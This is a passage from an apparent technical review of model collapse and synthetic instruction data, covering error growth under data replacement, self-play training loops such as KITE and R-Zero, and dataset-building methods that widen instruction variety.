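In the first graph, A trains once on real data and then stays fixed. B learns from A, and C learns from B and from real data. In the second graph, A also learns from B. A and B then train only on each other's outputs, with no stable source, so their errors build up as in the replace regime. C also collapses, even though it trains on real data, because it keeps training on B's outputs.

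The full example has five models and a source of real data. Wu and colleagues simulated it for 50 rounds with five weights and 1,000 examples per arrow. With a fixed teacher, no model's error exceeded five times the comparison model's. After they added the one arrow back to the teacher, the highest ratio passed 80 and was still rising roughly linearly.

Access to real data therefore doesn't always protect a model, but it can delay the damage considerably. If 10% of C's data came from B and the rest were real, C would inherit only about 1% of B's squared error. The inherited error would eventually become large, but only after many rounds. The theorem also assumes that each source keeps supplying some minimum share of the data, so it doesn't apply if C's developers use B less and less.

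Loops between models don't always cause collapse. If models A and B learn from each other and A also receives real data each round, information from a stable source reaches both, and neither collapses. The condition rules out only closed groups of models that receive no outside information.

### Distillation from a stronger teacher

When Peng and colleagues replaced Alpaca's answers with GPT-4's, they discarded the old answers, as in the replace regime. But GPT-4 hadn't learned from the old answers, so their errors didn't carry over to the new ones. The linear result about growing error applies when the model that writes the new answers was fitted to the previous ones.

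In the linear model, a student's expected error is its teacher's error plus the error from its own limited sample. Suppose the limited sample always adds 0.1, and a builder re-answers the same inputs with three separately trained teachers whose errors are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, replacing the previous version of the dataset each time. Students trained on the successive versions have expected errors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15, improving despite the replacement because each teacher is better than the last.

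A fixed teacher is safe from growing error only in this limited sense. In every round, its students will still inherit any serious faults it has. Wu and colleagues also assume that the models would perform about equally well if each trained on real data. They note that a much weaker source could damage the models that learn from it, however the arrows between models are arranged. This is less of a concern when the teacher is stronger than the student.

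The theorem describes what happens as the number of rounds goes to infinity, so it is less informative about a short chain. Suppose one model trains on real data, a second trains on the first's answers, a third on the second's, and so on up to a ninth. Each model stays fixed after training. The first model is a stable source, so none of the others collapses under the definition. But if all nine train on samples of the same size, the ninth has nine times the first model's error, the same as under replacement. For a chain this short, the error added at each step matters more than whether the graph meets the condition.

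Distillation could become a loop if new teachers learned from their students' outputs, for example through text on the web. Base models already seem to pick up text from other assistants this way, as the previous section described. The loop would still be stable under Wu and colleagues' condition if enough of the teachers' training data still came from outside the loop. Human writing in pretraining data can provide this, although later fine-tuning only on the model's own answers is much closer to replacement.

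### A direction that the inputs never contain

Gerstgrasser and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both assume in their linear results that the inputs have full column rank, which means that the examples contain enough independent variation to determine every weight. An instruction dataset may not meet the equivalent requirement, since it can leave out an entire kind of task.

Suppose the correct answer is 2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ and the noise variance is 1. The dataset has 1,000 rows. In 990 of them the input is (1, 0), a common kind of request, and in the other ten it is (0, 1), a rare kind. Now suppose a filter removes the ten rare rows before training, so *x*₂ is zero in every remaining row.

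The model can still learn the first weight very accurately. But the data contain no information about the second weight, because 3 × 0 is the same as 5 × 0 or 100 × 0. The usual convention is to choose the smallest weights that fit the data, which sets the second weight to zero. The model then answers the rare request with 0 instead of 3, a squared error of 9.

The table compares the tenth model under different regimes. The user average assumes that 1% of real requests are of the rare kind, as in the original dataset.

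| Training data | Error on common request | Error on rare request | Average over training inputs | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 rows, replace | 0.010 | 1.0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| All 1,000 rows, accumulate | 0.0016 | 0.15 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| Rare rows removed, accumulate | 0.0016 | 9 | 0.0016 | 0.092 |

When data accumulates, removing the rare rows lowers the model's average error on its training inputs, because that average no longer includes the weight that is harder to estimate. For real users, the average error becomes about 30 times as large. A developer whose test questions had gone through the same filter would see only the apparent improvement.

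New answers can't fix this, because even if a perfect teacher answers the remaining 990 inputs, every correct answer is still 2, apart from noise, and the second weight stays at zero. The same happens if a hundred different teachers answer them, or if the developer keeps every answer from every round. The model has avoided collapse in the sense that its average error on its training distribution stays bounded, but it has never learned to handle the rare request.

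Comparing the model with one trained on real answers wouldn't reveal the problem either. In their linear analysis, Wu and colleagues give the comparison model the same inputs with correct answers. If we extend that setup to this example, the comparison model would also have a second weight of zero. Both models would have an error of 9 on the rare request, so the ratio of their errors would be 1.

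The first two rows of the table show a different problem, which does involve repeated training. The second weight depends on only ten examples, so each round of replacement adds 99 times as much error to it as to the first. The model therefore gets worse at rare requests first, even when they remain in the dataset. Accumulation keeps this error bounded as long as the rare examples stay in the dataset.

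Theory about the loss of rare material is much less developed than theory about average error. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no work linking data replacement or accumulation to any definition of collapse not based on average error. They thought error was unlikely to grow catastrophically under realistic pretraining conditions, because real data remain available, but that models would lose some rare material. They couldn't say how much or how quickly.

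The two processes can also interact. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* studies a procedure that selects variables before fitting a model, and whether answers generated over successive rounds can make it discard variables that matter. In instruction data, the nearest equivalent is the filter described earlier that discards an instruction if the teacher never solves it, so models trained in later rounds cannot learn from it.

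Unlike the model in this example, a language model doesn't start fine-tuning with every weight at zero. If pretraining had already set the second weight to 2.5, ordinary gradient training on the 990 common rows would leave it there, because those rows give it a gradient of zero. The error on the rare request would then be 0.25 instead of 9. In a real network, the parameters affect many tasks at once, so training on common requests could improve or damage the rare skill.

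If pretraining hasn't taught the skill, the remedy is to add inputs that require it. Ten new rows with the input (0, 1), answered by a teacher with the right weights and the usual noise, would reduce the expected error on the rare request from 9 to 0.1, while a million new answers to the common request would leave it at 9.

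## What happens when a model is tuned on its own instructions round after round?

The theory of collapse mostly assumes that training inputs come from the same distribution in every round, but that distribution can change when a model writes its own instructions. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, such models usually improve for a few rounds, then level off or lose part of the gain, but their average scores rarely fall below where they started. The gains tend to last longer when something outside the loop, such as a stronger model or a small set of human examples, helps with the instructions or the answers.

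### Self-written instructions, outside answers

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called KITE. It starts with human-written problems from four benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, and the science and mathematics parts of MMLU-Pro and GPQA. In each round, the current model writes 2,000 new instructions, a filter keeps 500, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini checks a draft answer to each. The researchers add the new rows to all the earlier ones, including the human data, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model on the whole set. Because each round uses a fresh copy, a bad round can affect later models only through the rows it adds.

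GPT-5 mini acts as a teacher as well as a checker, because its prompt instructs it to replace a wrong draft with the correct answer. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their work as a study of self-generated instructions rather than fully closed self-improvement.

### Strong skills rise and weak skills fall

The researchers used DINA, a model from educational testing, to find out how training affects separate skills. A language model tags each problem with the skills it requires. DINA assumes that a test-taker solves a problem only if it has mastered all of those skills, apart from occasional slips and lucky guesses. It uses the right and wrong answers to estimate the probability that the test-taker has mastered each skill.

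On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was already strong at problems about data and money, and training on accumulated synthetic data raised its estimated mastery of both. Its estimated mastery of algebra and scheduling started low and fell further. Luo and colleagues call this a polarisation of competence and report a similar pattern on the other three benchmarks. The synthetic instructions in this test came from ordinary few-shot prompting, not from KITE. In the main results, training on data from that method barely changed Llama's GSM8K score (78.3% before, 78.0% after), so gains and losses on different skills can cancel out in the average.

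Random error would tend to produce the opposite pattern, since unusually low estimates tend to rise when the test is repeated. But the size of the changes is hard to interpret. DINA's slip and guess rates are normally estimated from many students, but the researchers had only one model to test, so they set both rates at 10%. Suppose 20 problems each require the same single skill, and the probability of mastery before the test is 50%. DINA's formula then gives a 99% chance of mastery if the model solves 11 problems and a 1% chance if it solves 9. Most real problems need several skills, which makes the estimates less extreme, but a small change in accuracy can still produce a large change in estimated mastery.

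### How KITE chooses instructions

KITE turns the weakest skills into short descriptions, then prompts the model to write problems that require those skills. It also makes unusual text more likely by multiplying the probability of each possible next token by the token's rank to the power of 0.75. Relative to the most likely token, the second most likely becomes 1.7 times as likely as before, and the tenth 5.6 times. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a similar system, DiagEvo, which records recurring causes of error and uses them to prompt new questions.

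Next, the model answers each new instruction ten times. KITE uses embeddings to measure how much the answers differ in meaning, giving more weight to answers with higher probability under the model. Each instruction's score is the logarithm of a weighted Vendi score of order 2. KITE drops the lowest-scoring fifth of instructions, which are probably too easy or consistently answered wrongly, and the highest-scoring fifth, which are probably too hard for the model.

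The score may not separate these cases well. As the paper defines it, the score compares each distance with the median distance among the same ten answers. Ten paraphrases of one solution can therefore score as high as ten different solutions.

Targeting weak skills seems to matter most. With Llama-3-8B, the full method averaged 45.2% on the four tests. Without the targeting, the average fell to 43.2%, slightly below the starting model's 43.45%. The average was 43.9% when the researchers replaced the filter with a simpler measure of uncertainty, and 44.9% without the rank adjustment. They left diagnosing the separate skills again after KITE to future work, so there is no direct evidence that the weak skills recovered.

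### Results for five models

The table gives average scores after five rounds. Like KITE, the Self-Instruct version keeps the human data and uses answers from GPT-5 mini, but it doesn't target weak skills or filter by uncertainty.

| Starting model | Before training | Human data only | Self-Instruct | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 72.86 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 61.52 |
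| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 48.44 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 45.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 59.19 |

KITE beats human data alone by 0.7 to 1.0 points. In a longer run with Llama-3.2-3B, scores on all four tests kept rising through nine rounds, though by less each time.

These margins are small, and they may be less certain than the paper suggests. It describes the scores as averages over three runs, but every MATH score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 500. That would be very unlikely for so many three-run averages, so the table may show single runs. KITE does come first for all five models, which is better evidence than any one margin.

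Luo and colleagues argue that GPT-5 mini's answers can't explain KITE's advantage, because Self-Instruct used the same source of answers and still did worse than human data alone. This shows that good answers weren't enough on their own, but KITE may still need them, because it picks problems on which the model is unsure, where a stronger model's corrections are probably most useful.

### What "collapse" means in these results

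The paper defines collapse as a drop in performance on held-out tests, and no average in the table fell. Even with plain Self-Instruct, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct's average rose from 71.10 to 71.45, and the other four models gained between 0.3 and 0.5 points.

Luo and colleagues explain that keeping the human data rules out a catastrophic fall. They treat failure to beat human data alone as the problem, and Self-Instruct scored 0.5 to 0.9 points below that baseline. Adding the extra instructions was therefore slightly worse than leaving them out, even though the models still improved. Of the eight definitions of collapse, this result is closest to the one in which extra data helps less than expected. Polarisation is closer to the loss of rare material, but the evidence for it comes from the skill estimates, which are much less reliable than test scores.

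Only one experiment in the paper shows a decline over successive rounds. Five rounds of training on text that Llama-3-8B had generated with high randomness made the model steadily worse at predicting Wikipedia articles. A version of KITE without skill targeting kept its performance stable.

### Models that check their own answers

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) identifies stability as the central issue in research on self-play, in which models learn from problems they invent. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with two copies of a base model and no training problems. One copy, the challenger, writes mathematics problems. The other, the solver, answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The challenger earns the highest reward when exactly half of the answers match the label. The solver then trains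 on problems where three to seven of its ten answers matched. Each round uses new problems, but both copies carry their weights over from the previous round.

| Base model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

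Huang and colleagues call the later decline a collapse. All three models lost part of their gain on mathematics tests but stayed well above their starting scores. The larger models peaked later, so much larger models might improve for longer.

One likely cause of the decline is wrong labels. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, 79% of the labels were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. As the problems get harder, the solver's most common answer is more often a mistake, and training then rewards the solver for repeating it.

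The questions can also become repetitive. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran R-Zero in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* and measured the variety of word pairs in its questions. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later rose, but only as the questions became much longer, which adds new word pairs but not new ideas. In Huang and colleagues' own run with an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 48.6 to 53.6 over the first 45 steps. The two papers may count steps differently, but the figures suggest that accuracy can keep rising while the range of questions shrinks.

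*R-Diverse* supports the second explanation. It keeps R-Zero's method of labelling by majority vote but changes how repetition is discouraged. It translates each question into a short program that would solve it, compares the programs, and penalises questions that resemble any from earlier rounds. It also takes about 30% of the solver's training data from earlier rounds. The 4-billion-parameter model improved over five rounds and reached 52.6 on mathematics, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. Since the labels still came from the solver, wrong labels can't be the only reason R-Zero declined so early, though reusing earlier questions may also have contributed to the improvement.

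### Adding a few human examples

Yu and colleagues tried to stabilise self-play with human data. Their system, R-Few, shows the challenger up to five human examples before it writes a question and also trains the solver on human examples. Using 5% of a 232,000-example collection, R-Few raised Qwen3-8B's average score on nine mathematics and general reasoning tests from 49.9 to 56.7, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero. A model trained on the entire collection scored 56.0. The variety and length of R-Few's questions stayed stable over ten rounds.

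R-Few used human data in both the instructions and the solver's training, and the experiments didn't separate the two, so it is unclear whether the challenger needed human questions to imitate or the solver needed some reliably correct answers.

The order of training may matter as well. In *R-Zero*, a 4-billion-parameter model trained first through self-play and then on human-labelled problems scored 51.3, while one trained only on the human problems scored 49.0. Self-written problems can therefore help prepare a model for human data. In KITE's setting, though, adding untargeted instructions to the human data gave worse results than leaving them out.

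### Does a better checker help?

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes self-play in which one model proposes programming problems and solves them, and running the code provides a reliable check. Even so, Yu and colleagues found that it scored slightly lower than R-Zero with the 4-billion-parameter model, at 46.9 against 48.2. The tests covered mathematics and general reasoning rather than code, which may have put it at a disadvantage. But reliable checking also does not by itself widen the range of tasks.

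*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to score answers to open-ended requests, which a program can't check this way, and trains the judge along with the challenger and solver. In each round, the judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. The solver's answer should be better than the challenger's, and an answer built from solutions to smaller subtasks should be better than the solver's direct answer.

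The second assumption was wrong at first. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers, those built from subtasks won 21% of the time in the first round and 70% to 80% later. The other kind of pair became less reliable, with the solver's answers beating the challenger's in 88% of comparisons at first and about 66% later.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
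| None | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero with a trained judge | 54.38 | 20.81 |

J-Zero improved through all ten rounds, while the version with a fixed judge levelled off after three and R-Zero peaked at round two. Chu and colleagues attribute the lasting improvement to training the judge. On tests with checkable answers, however, the fixed-judge version already achieved about two-thirds of J-Zero's lead over R-Zero. That judge was an existing model trained to predict which answers people prefer, so the system has an outside source of information even though it starts with no tasks.

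### New answers to the same prompts

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, kept the prompts fixed and let only the answers change. They first trained a model to show a trait, such as superstitious optimism, then had it answer a set of prompts about personal dilemmas. Each later model started from the same original model and trained only on its predecessor's unchecked answers (the replace regime).

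The traits usually stayed constant or faded. When each round had 250 or 1,000 examples, a mystical writing style stayed about equally strong, in some runs for 20 rounds. Some runs with very little data strengthened a trait, but the effect was fragile. With 24 initial examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, superstitious optimism grew until the answers were mostly emojis, but with 26 initial examples it almost vanished by the sixth round.

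In preference training, however, traits often grew stronger round after round when each model continued from the previous one's weights. The researchers treated the latest model's answers as better than the original model's. When they restarted from the original model each time, the growth mostly disappeared. KITE also restarts, whereas R-Zero carries its weights forward, which may partly explain why their results differ. Roe and colleagues measured traits and coherence, not skills, so their results don't rule out a gradual loss of ability.

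### How these loops differ from dataset derivation

| Experiment | Who writes the instructions | Who supplies or checks the answers | Training data in each round | Rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITE | The model | GPT-5 mini | Human data and all rounds so far | 5, or 9 for one model | Small, shrinking gains |
| R-Zero | The model | The model's majority vote | New questions | 4 | Gains, then a partial loss |
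| R-Diverse | The model | The model's majority vote | New questions and some old ones | 5 | Continued gains |
| R-Few | The model, often shown human examples | Majority vote, plus human answers | New questions and human data | 10 | Higher scores, stable variety |
| J-Zero | The model | A judge trained in the loop | New questions | 10 | Continued gains |
| Roe and colleagues' fine-tuning | Nobody, since the prompts are fixed | Nobody checks the model's answers | Only the latest answers | Up to 20 | Traits mostly persist or fade |

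In ordinary derivation, a stronger teacher usually writes the answers, and the student rarely writes anything for the next dataset. R-Zero instead uses the same model to supply the questions and the labels, so its decline is poor evidence that training on problems copied from NuminaMath and answered by a stronger teacher will harm a model.

KITE is closer to ordinary derivation because a stronger model supplies the answers. Its results are most relevant to builders who generate instructions from seeds, as the original Self-Instruct did. They suggest that correct answers don't make up for instructions that concentrate on what the model already does well. Roe and colleagues' experiment resembles re-answering, except that a model trained on the previous answers writes the new ones.

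## Which ways of building datasets widen the range of instructions?

Dataset builders can widen the range of instructions by adding ones that earlier datasets lack. They can also slow the narrowing by keeping heavily reused instructions from crowding out the rest. The clearest gains in trained models have come from basing new instructions on documents and from using rare, difficult instructions as seeds. Sampling from source datasets has so far raised only a variety score.

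| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from source datasets | Copies that build up through derivation and merging | Slightly higher variety score, no trained model |
| Adding a neglected source | Builders relying on the same few collections | Gains too small to trust |
| Writing instructions from documents | New instructions that stay close to seeds or to a model's habits | Better models, though variety isn't the only difference |
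| Choosing rare and difficult seeds | Loss of rare topics | Better models, including in subsets of equal size |
| Removing repeated instructions | Copies with different answers | No consistent gain in one experiment |
| Limiting repeats | Extra weight for heavily reused instructions | No direct test |
| Publishing lineage records | Reuse that builders don't notice | Helps find leaked questions, no trained model |

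### Sampling from source datasets

A builder can avoid much of the repetition that merging causes by sampling directly from source datasets instead of datasets derived from them. Li and colleagues call this provenance-based sampling. They took the 212 source datasets in their lineage graph, excluded any that no other dataset used, and ranked the rest by number of direct descendants. They also dropped niche subjects and material that wasn't in question-and-answer form, such as Wikipedia articles. This left 31 datasets with about 8.7 million rows.

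Next they removed non-English text and very long or short rows, then exact copies of questions, then near-copies. The final dataset had 570,000 instructions, about 7% of the 8.7 million rows. Its Vendi score was 452.44, compared with 437.76 for OpenHermes-2.5, the most varied of the eight public datasets described earlier.

Li and colleagues attribute this 3% lead to the use of source datasets, but other differences could explain it. They removed repeated questions from their own dataset and don't report doing the same to OpenHermes. In the earlier merging example, uneven copying alone lowered the score by 8%.

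The choice of subjects could matter just as much. Judging by their names, ten of the 31 datasets are about code, nine about science and four about mathematics. The list leaves out MATH, GSM8K and APPS, although these are among the most reused datasets in the graph. The researchers could have isolated the effect of using sources by building a second dataset from derived collections, with the same mix of subjects and with copies removed in the same way. They didn't train a model on the new dataset, so it's unclear whether its variety is useful.

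Going back to the sources also risks training on test questions, because many source datasets are benchmarks. One of the 31 is HARP, which Huang and colleagues classify as a test set with no official training portion. Another is a collection of AIME exam problems from 1983 to 2024, so a model trained on it couldn't be tested fairly on AIME24. The published procedure has no step for removing benchmark questions, even though Li and colleagues advise other builders to exclude them.

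The method also depends on correct records of where each dataset came from. At least two of the 31 datasets appear to be derived from others. Another comes from Magpie, so it may contain near-copies of the generating model's training data.

### Adding a neglected source

Huang and colleagues used their tracing of mathematics problems to find material that later datasets had rarely reused, and chose the Stack Exchange forum problems that DeepMath had introduced. They built a new dataset, DAPO++, by replacing the leaked benchmark problems in DAPO-Math-17k with forum problems.

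They excluded multiple-choice questions from the forum problems because a model can answer them correctly by guessing. They also trained a separate model on each source and compared it with the base model to find problems that only the trained model solved.

The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests after reinforcement learning. The researchers had removed leaked problems from all the datasets.

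| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.8 | 18.6 |
| DAPO++ | 15.7 | 29.6 |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 15.0 | 29.3 |
| DeepMath-103K | 15.4 | 25.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 14.7 | 26.1 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 15.1 | 25.1 |
| OpenR1-Math | 14.0 | 25.0 |

DAPO++ scores highest for both models, but its lead over DAPO is too small to trust. The paper gives two averages for the 8B model trained on cleaned DAPO data, 29.3 and 29.6, and the higher one equals the DAPO++ score. Huang and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, which would show how much scores vary by chance.

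The 0.7-point lead for the 1.7B model is larger but uneven. DAPO++ did 2.4 points better on AIME24 and 2.6 points worse on AIME25. Both differences are smaller than the 3.3 points that one question is worth on these exams.

Even a reliable gain wouldn't show that the new source caused it, because the replacement problems were chosen to be learnable as well as new, and no version used learnable problems from familiar sources. DeepMath, a larger test of the same forum material, did well with the 1.7B model but scored 4.2 points below DAPO with the 8B model.

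The forum problems weren't an especially strong source on their own either. The 1.7B model averaged 19.8 over eight tests when trained on them alone, compared with 15.5 for the base model. Apart from GSM8K, which did very badly, all 22 sources gave averages between 19.6 and 21.9 when used alone. Even a set of 1,829 basic arithmetic problems reached 20.0. For a model this small, much of the gain seems to come from practice at solving problems rather than from anything specific to a source.

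Selecting problems this way also takes a lot of compute. One training run for the 1.7B model took about three days on eight GPUs, so 22 such runs would take about two months on one machine.

### Writing instructions from documents

A model that writes instructions from a few examples tends to stay close to them. Documents can supply subjects that the model wouldn't have produced, and real user requests can supply ways of asking. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) combined documents and user requests on a very large scale.

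The process started with about 21.5 million queries from search engines, forums, chat logs and existing instruction datasets. After filtering, a small model turned about 18 million of these into templates by replacing specific details with labelled blanks. An embedding model then matched each web document with templates that could be filled in and answered using the document. Another small model filled in the blanks and wrote an answer, at least 80% of which had to be copied from the document. Finally, a judge model discarded poor results.

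In one example, the template is a question about the effects of a medical or psychological condition. The matching document is a mailing list message about dental care for people with diabetes. The resulting instruction is "what effects does diabetes have?", but the answer covers only gum disease, dry mouth and related problems. An answer copied from a document may be accurate but incomplete, because the document was written about a narrower topic than the instruction.

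On one large web collection, the method produced about 1.08 billion instructions from 4.3 million different templates. No template accounted for more than 0.09% of the instructions. Patel and colleagues also fitted a formula to the growth in the number of templates, where *x* is the number of documents and *y* the number of templates used at least once:

*y* = 16,891 × *x*⁰·²⁴

With ten times as many documents, *y* rises by a factor of 10⁰·²⁴, or about 1.74. For example, going from one million to ten million documents raises the number of templates from about 465,000 to 808,000. If the number of instructions also grows tenfold, each template is used nearly six times as often on average. Doubling the number of templates takes about 18 times as many documents.

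The formula is only a rough guide. Even if each of the 1.08 billion instructions came from a different document, the formula would predict only about 2.5 million templates, but the researchers counted 4.3 million. The number of templates also measures only one kind of variety. A request to summarise a topic can lead to very different tasks depending on the document, so extra documents still add new subjects after new templates become rare.

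The matching step also narrowed the range of requests. Stack Exchange supplied about half of the original queries but at most 1% of the final instructions. GooAQ, a set of questions from search engines, supplied about 14% of the queries and half of the final instructions. Patel and colleagues found that complex templates were hard to match and fill, which probably favoured short search questions.

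To test the data, the researchers trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch, using the same number of tokens each time. In the larger experiment, the FineInstructions model scored 33.0% on MixEval, a mixture of questions from existing benchmarks. A model trained on the original documents scored 24.0%, and one trained on questions and answers from an earlier method scored 27.1%. In comparisons with each of four other models on typical user requests, a judge model preferred the FineInstructions model's answers 64% to 76% of the time.

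This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it concerns pretraining, not post-training. The earlier method also produced questions that often made no sense without the document. The researchers didn't train a model on the same documents with fewer templates, so the results don't show how much the variety of requests contributed.

### Inventing a reason to ask

Zhu and colleagues tested a document-based method called attributed grounding in post-training. Before writing an instruction from a document, a model invents a person who might read the document and a reason that person would want help. For example, from a scientific abstract about thyroid tests, it invented a researcher developing a diagnostic tool, who asks how to design one that avoids the limitations of current tests.

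To test whether this step helps, the researchers also generated instructions from examples alone, without documents or invented people. They trained Llama-3-8B on 100,000 instructions of each kind. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| How the instructions were written | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| From documents, with invented users | 15.6 | 58.3 |
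| The same, but with general web documents only | 15.5 | 50.3 |
| From examples similar to each other | 10.9 | 45.3 |
| From randomly chosen examples | 10.6 | 43.8 |

Grounding helped on both tests, even though Llama-3-8B wrote the grounded instructions and the much larger Llama-3-70B wrote the others. But the grounded instructions had also been filtered for quality and topic, and Zhu and colleagues don't describe similar filters for the others. The second row shows that without the documents about mathematics and code, the model lost 8 points on GSM8K but almost nothing on AlpacaEval, so a developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have missed the loss.

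Preference training allowed a better comparison of instructions because the same teacher, Llama-3-70B, wrote all the answers. In each run, the researchers took a model they had already trained on their full dataset of a million instructions and trained it further using 100,000 instructions from one of four datasets. Llama-3-70B answered each instruction five times, and a scoring model picked the best and worst answers for training.

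| Source of instructions | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed grounding | 33.8 | 24.8 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 28.9 | 19.6 |
| GenQA | 28.5 | 17.4 |
| MAmmoTH2 | 28.5 | 15.6 |

The grounded instructions did best on both tests, including Arena-Hard, which has harder requests. MAmmoTH2 did worse even though it also takes its questions from web documents, so using documents doesn't guarantee a good result. Difficulty may explain much of the grounded instructions' advantage, because the researchers selected them partly for being demanding.

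Longer answers may also explain some of the grounded data's advantage. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on 100,000 examples from each dataset. The model trained on grounded data won 22.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons, and the one trained on OpenHermes won 13.2%. After a correction for answer length, the scores were nearly equal, at 24.3 and 24.9. The grounded data still gave a clear gain on the MATH benchmark (45.0 against 36.8), where a longer answer doesn't earn a higher score by itself.

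### Starting from rare and difficult instructions

A builder can search existing datasets, rather than new documents, for the instructions that random sampling tends to lose. Du and colleagues did this with their pool of seven million rows. A language model labelled each row with the knowledge and skills it required, which produced 21,378 labels after similar ones were merged. The researchers kept every instruction with a label that appeared fewer than 200 times, and 30% of those with a label that appeared 200 to 500 times. They also added instructions that needed more than four skills or that a base model handled poorly.

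This gave about 1.2 million seeds for the rewriting process described earlier. Llama-3-8B trained on the resulting dataset scored 36.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 35.3 on Arena-Hard. It scored 22.7 and 14.9 when trained on Magpie data, and Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 22.9 and 20.6.

Such large gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't come from the seeds alone. The researchers used an unnamed strong model to rewrite the instructions, so better responses could explain part of the improvement. Some of the baseline scores are also unreliable. Du and colleagues list scores of 9.94 and 4.4 for the first version of OpenHermes, while Zhu and colleagues list the same two numbers for OpenHermes-2.5, so at least one of the papers must have the wrong label.

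A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. Du and colleagues drew several subsets of 20,000 instructions from their own synthetic data and trained Llama-3-8B on each. The subsets differed in difficulty and coverage. To measure coverage, they divided a map of the instructions' meanings into cells and counted the cells that contained at least one instruction. Scores rose with both difficulty and coverage, and coverage seemed to matter more at this size. Of the evidence for these remedies, this most directly shows that a wider range of instructions improves a model, although it comes from only one base model.

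Selecting instructions by their rare labels has limits. The researchers treated labels that appeared fewer than 100 times as noise and deleted them, so the rarest kinds of request could enter the dataset only through another criterion. Labelling also requires a language model to read the whole pool, which takes far more computation than searching for duplicates. KITE, described in the previous section, needs no such pool because it generates instructions for a model's weak skills.

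### More varied answers to the same problems

Some methods meant to increase variety leave the instructions unchanged. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) had a model write five solutions to each programming problem, each time showing it the earlier solutions and asking for a different one. They then trained the model on all five as if it had written them independently. They use "coverage" to mean the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct, not the range of tasks in a dataset.

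On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, the share solved at least once in 100 attempts rose from 51% to 63%, but the success rate of a single attempt fell from 36% to 29%. The training set contained no new problems, so the method widens the range of solutions but not the range of instructions.

It could still help preserve instructions indirectly. A builder who discards every problem that the teacher never solves would keep more problems with a teacher trained this way, provided the teacher made many attempts at each. With only one attempt, the builder would keep fewer. Fithian and colleagues didn't test this use. Using several teachers could also help the builder keep problems that one of them can't solve.

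### Removing repeated instructions

Comparing whole rows misses repeats with different answers, as described earlier, so builders who want to find them have to compare the instructions alone.

A builder who finds repeated instructions can keep them, since several answers to one question can be as useful as answers to new questions. The builder could group rows by instruction, keep the useful answers, and report both the number of rows and the number of distinct instructions. Grouping also exposes errors. If two copies of a math problem have different final answers, at least one of the answers is wrong.

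In Guha and colleagues' science experiment, described earlier, removing near-copies of questions lowered scores when each question had one answer but slightly raised them when each had sixteen. Removing near-copies therefore doesn't seem to improve a reasoning model consistently, though it does make the row count a more accurate measure of how many different questions a dataset contains.

Matching by meaning catches more repeats but can delete different tasks by mistake. Zhu and colleagues grouped user requests whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.85 and kept one from each group. DeepMath's builders used a much higher threshold, 0.98, to count two mathematics problems as the same. Removing repeated requests also erases how common each one is, so a builder who wants to match real demand should record the counts first.

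### Limiting how often an instruction appears

A limit on repeats is a compromise between keeping every row and keeping one row per instruction. In the earlier merging example, dataset E contained 100 instructions from each of A, B and C, which appeared three times, twice and once respectively. If all the instructions are unrelated, a limit changes the Vendi score as follows:

| Most rows allowed per instruction | Total rows | Share from A | Vendi score |
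|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 600 | 50% | 275 |
| Two | 500 | 40% | 287 |
| One | 300 | 33% | 300 |

A limit of two answers per instruction recovers about half of the lost variety and keeps five-sixths of the rows. A developer can also balance the instructions without deleting rows, by drawing an instruction at random during training and then one of its answers. Neither approach restores an instruction that an earlier filter removed.

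Huang and colleagues came closest to testing such limits with a quality score for RLVR datasets, part of which penalises problems that appear in too many datasets. For the 8B model, the score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with test results across six datasets. But the reuse penalty makes up at most 1.4% of the overall score, so the correlation is almost no evidence that reuse does harm. The researchers also chose the score's settings by searching for good values, and they didn't train a model on data with a limit on repeats.

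### Publishing lineage records

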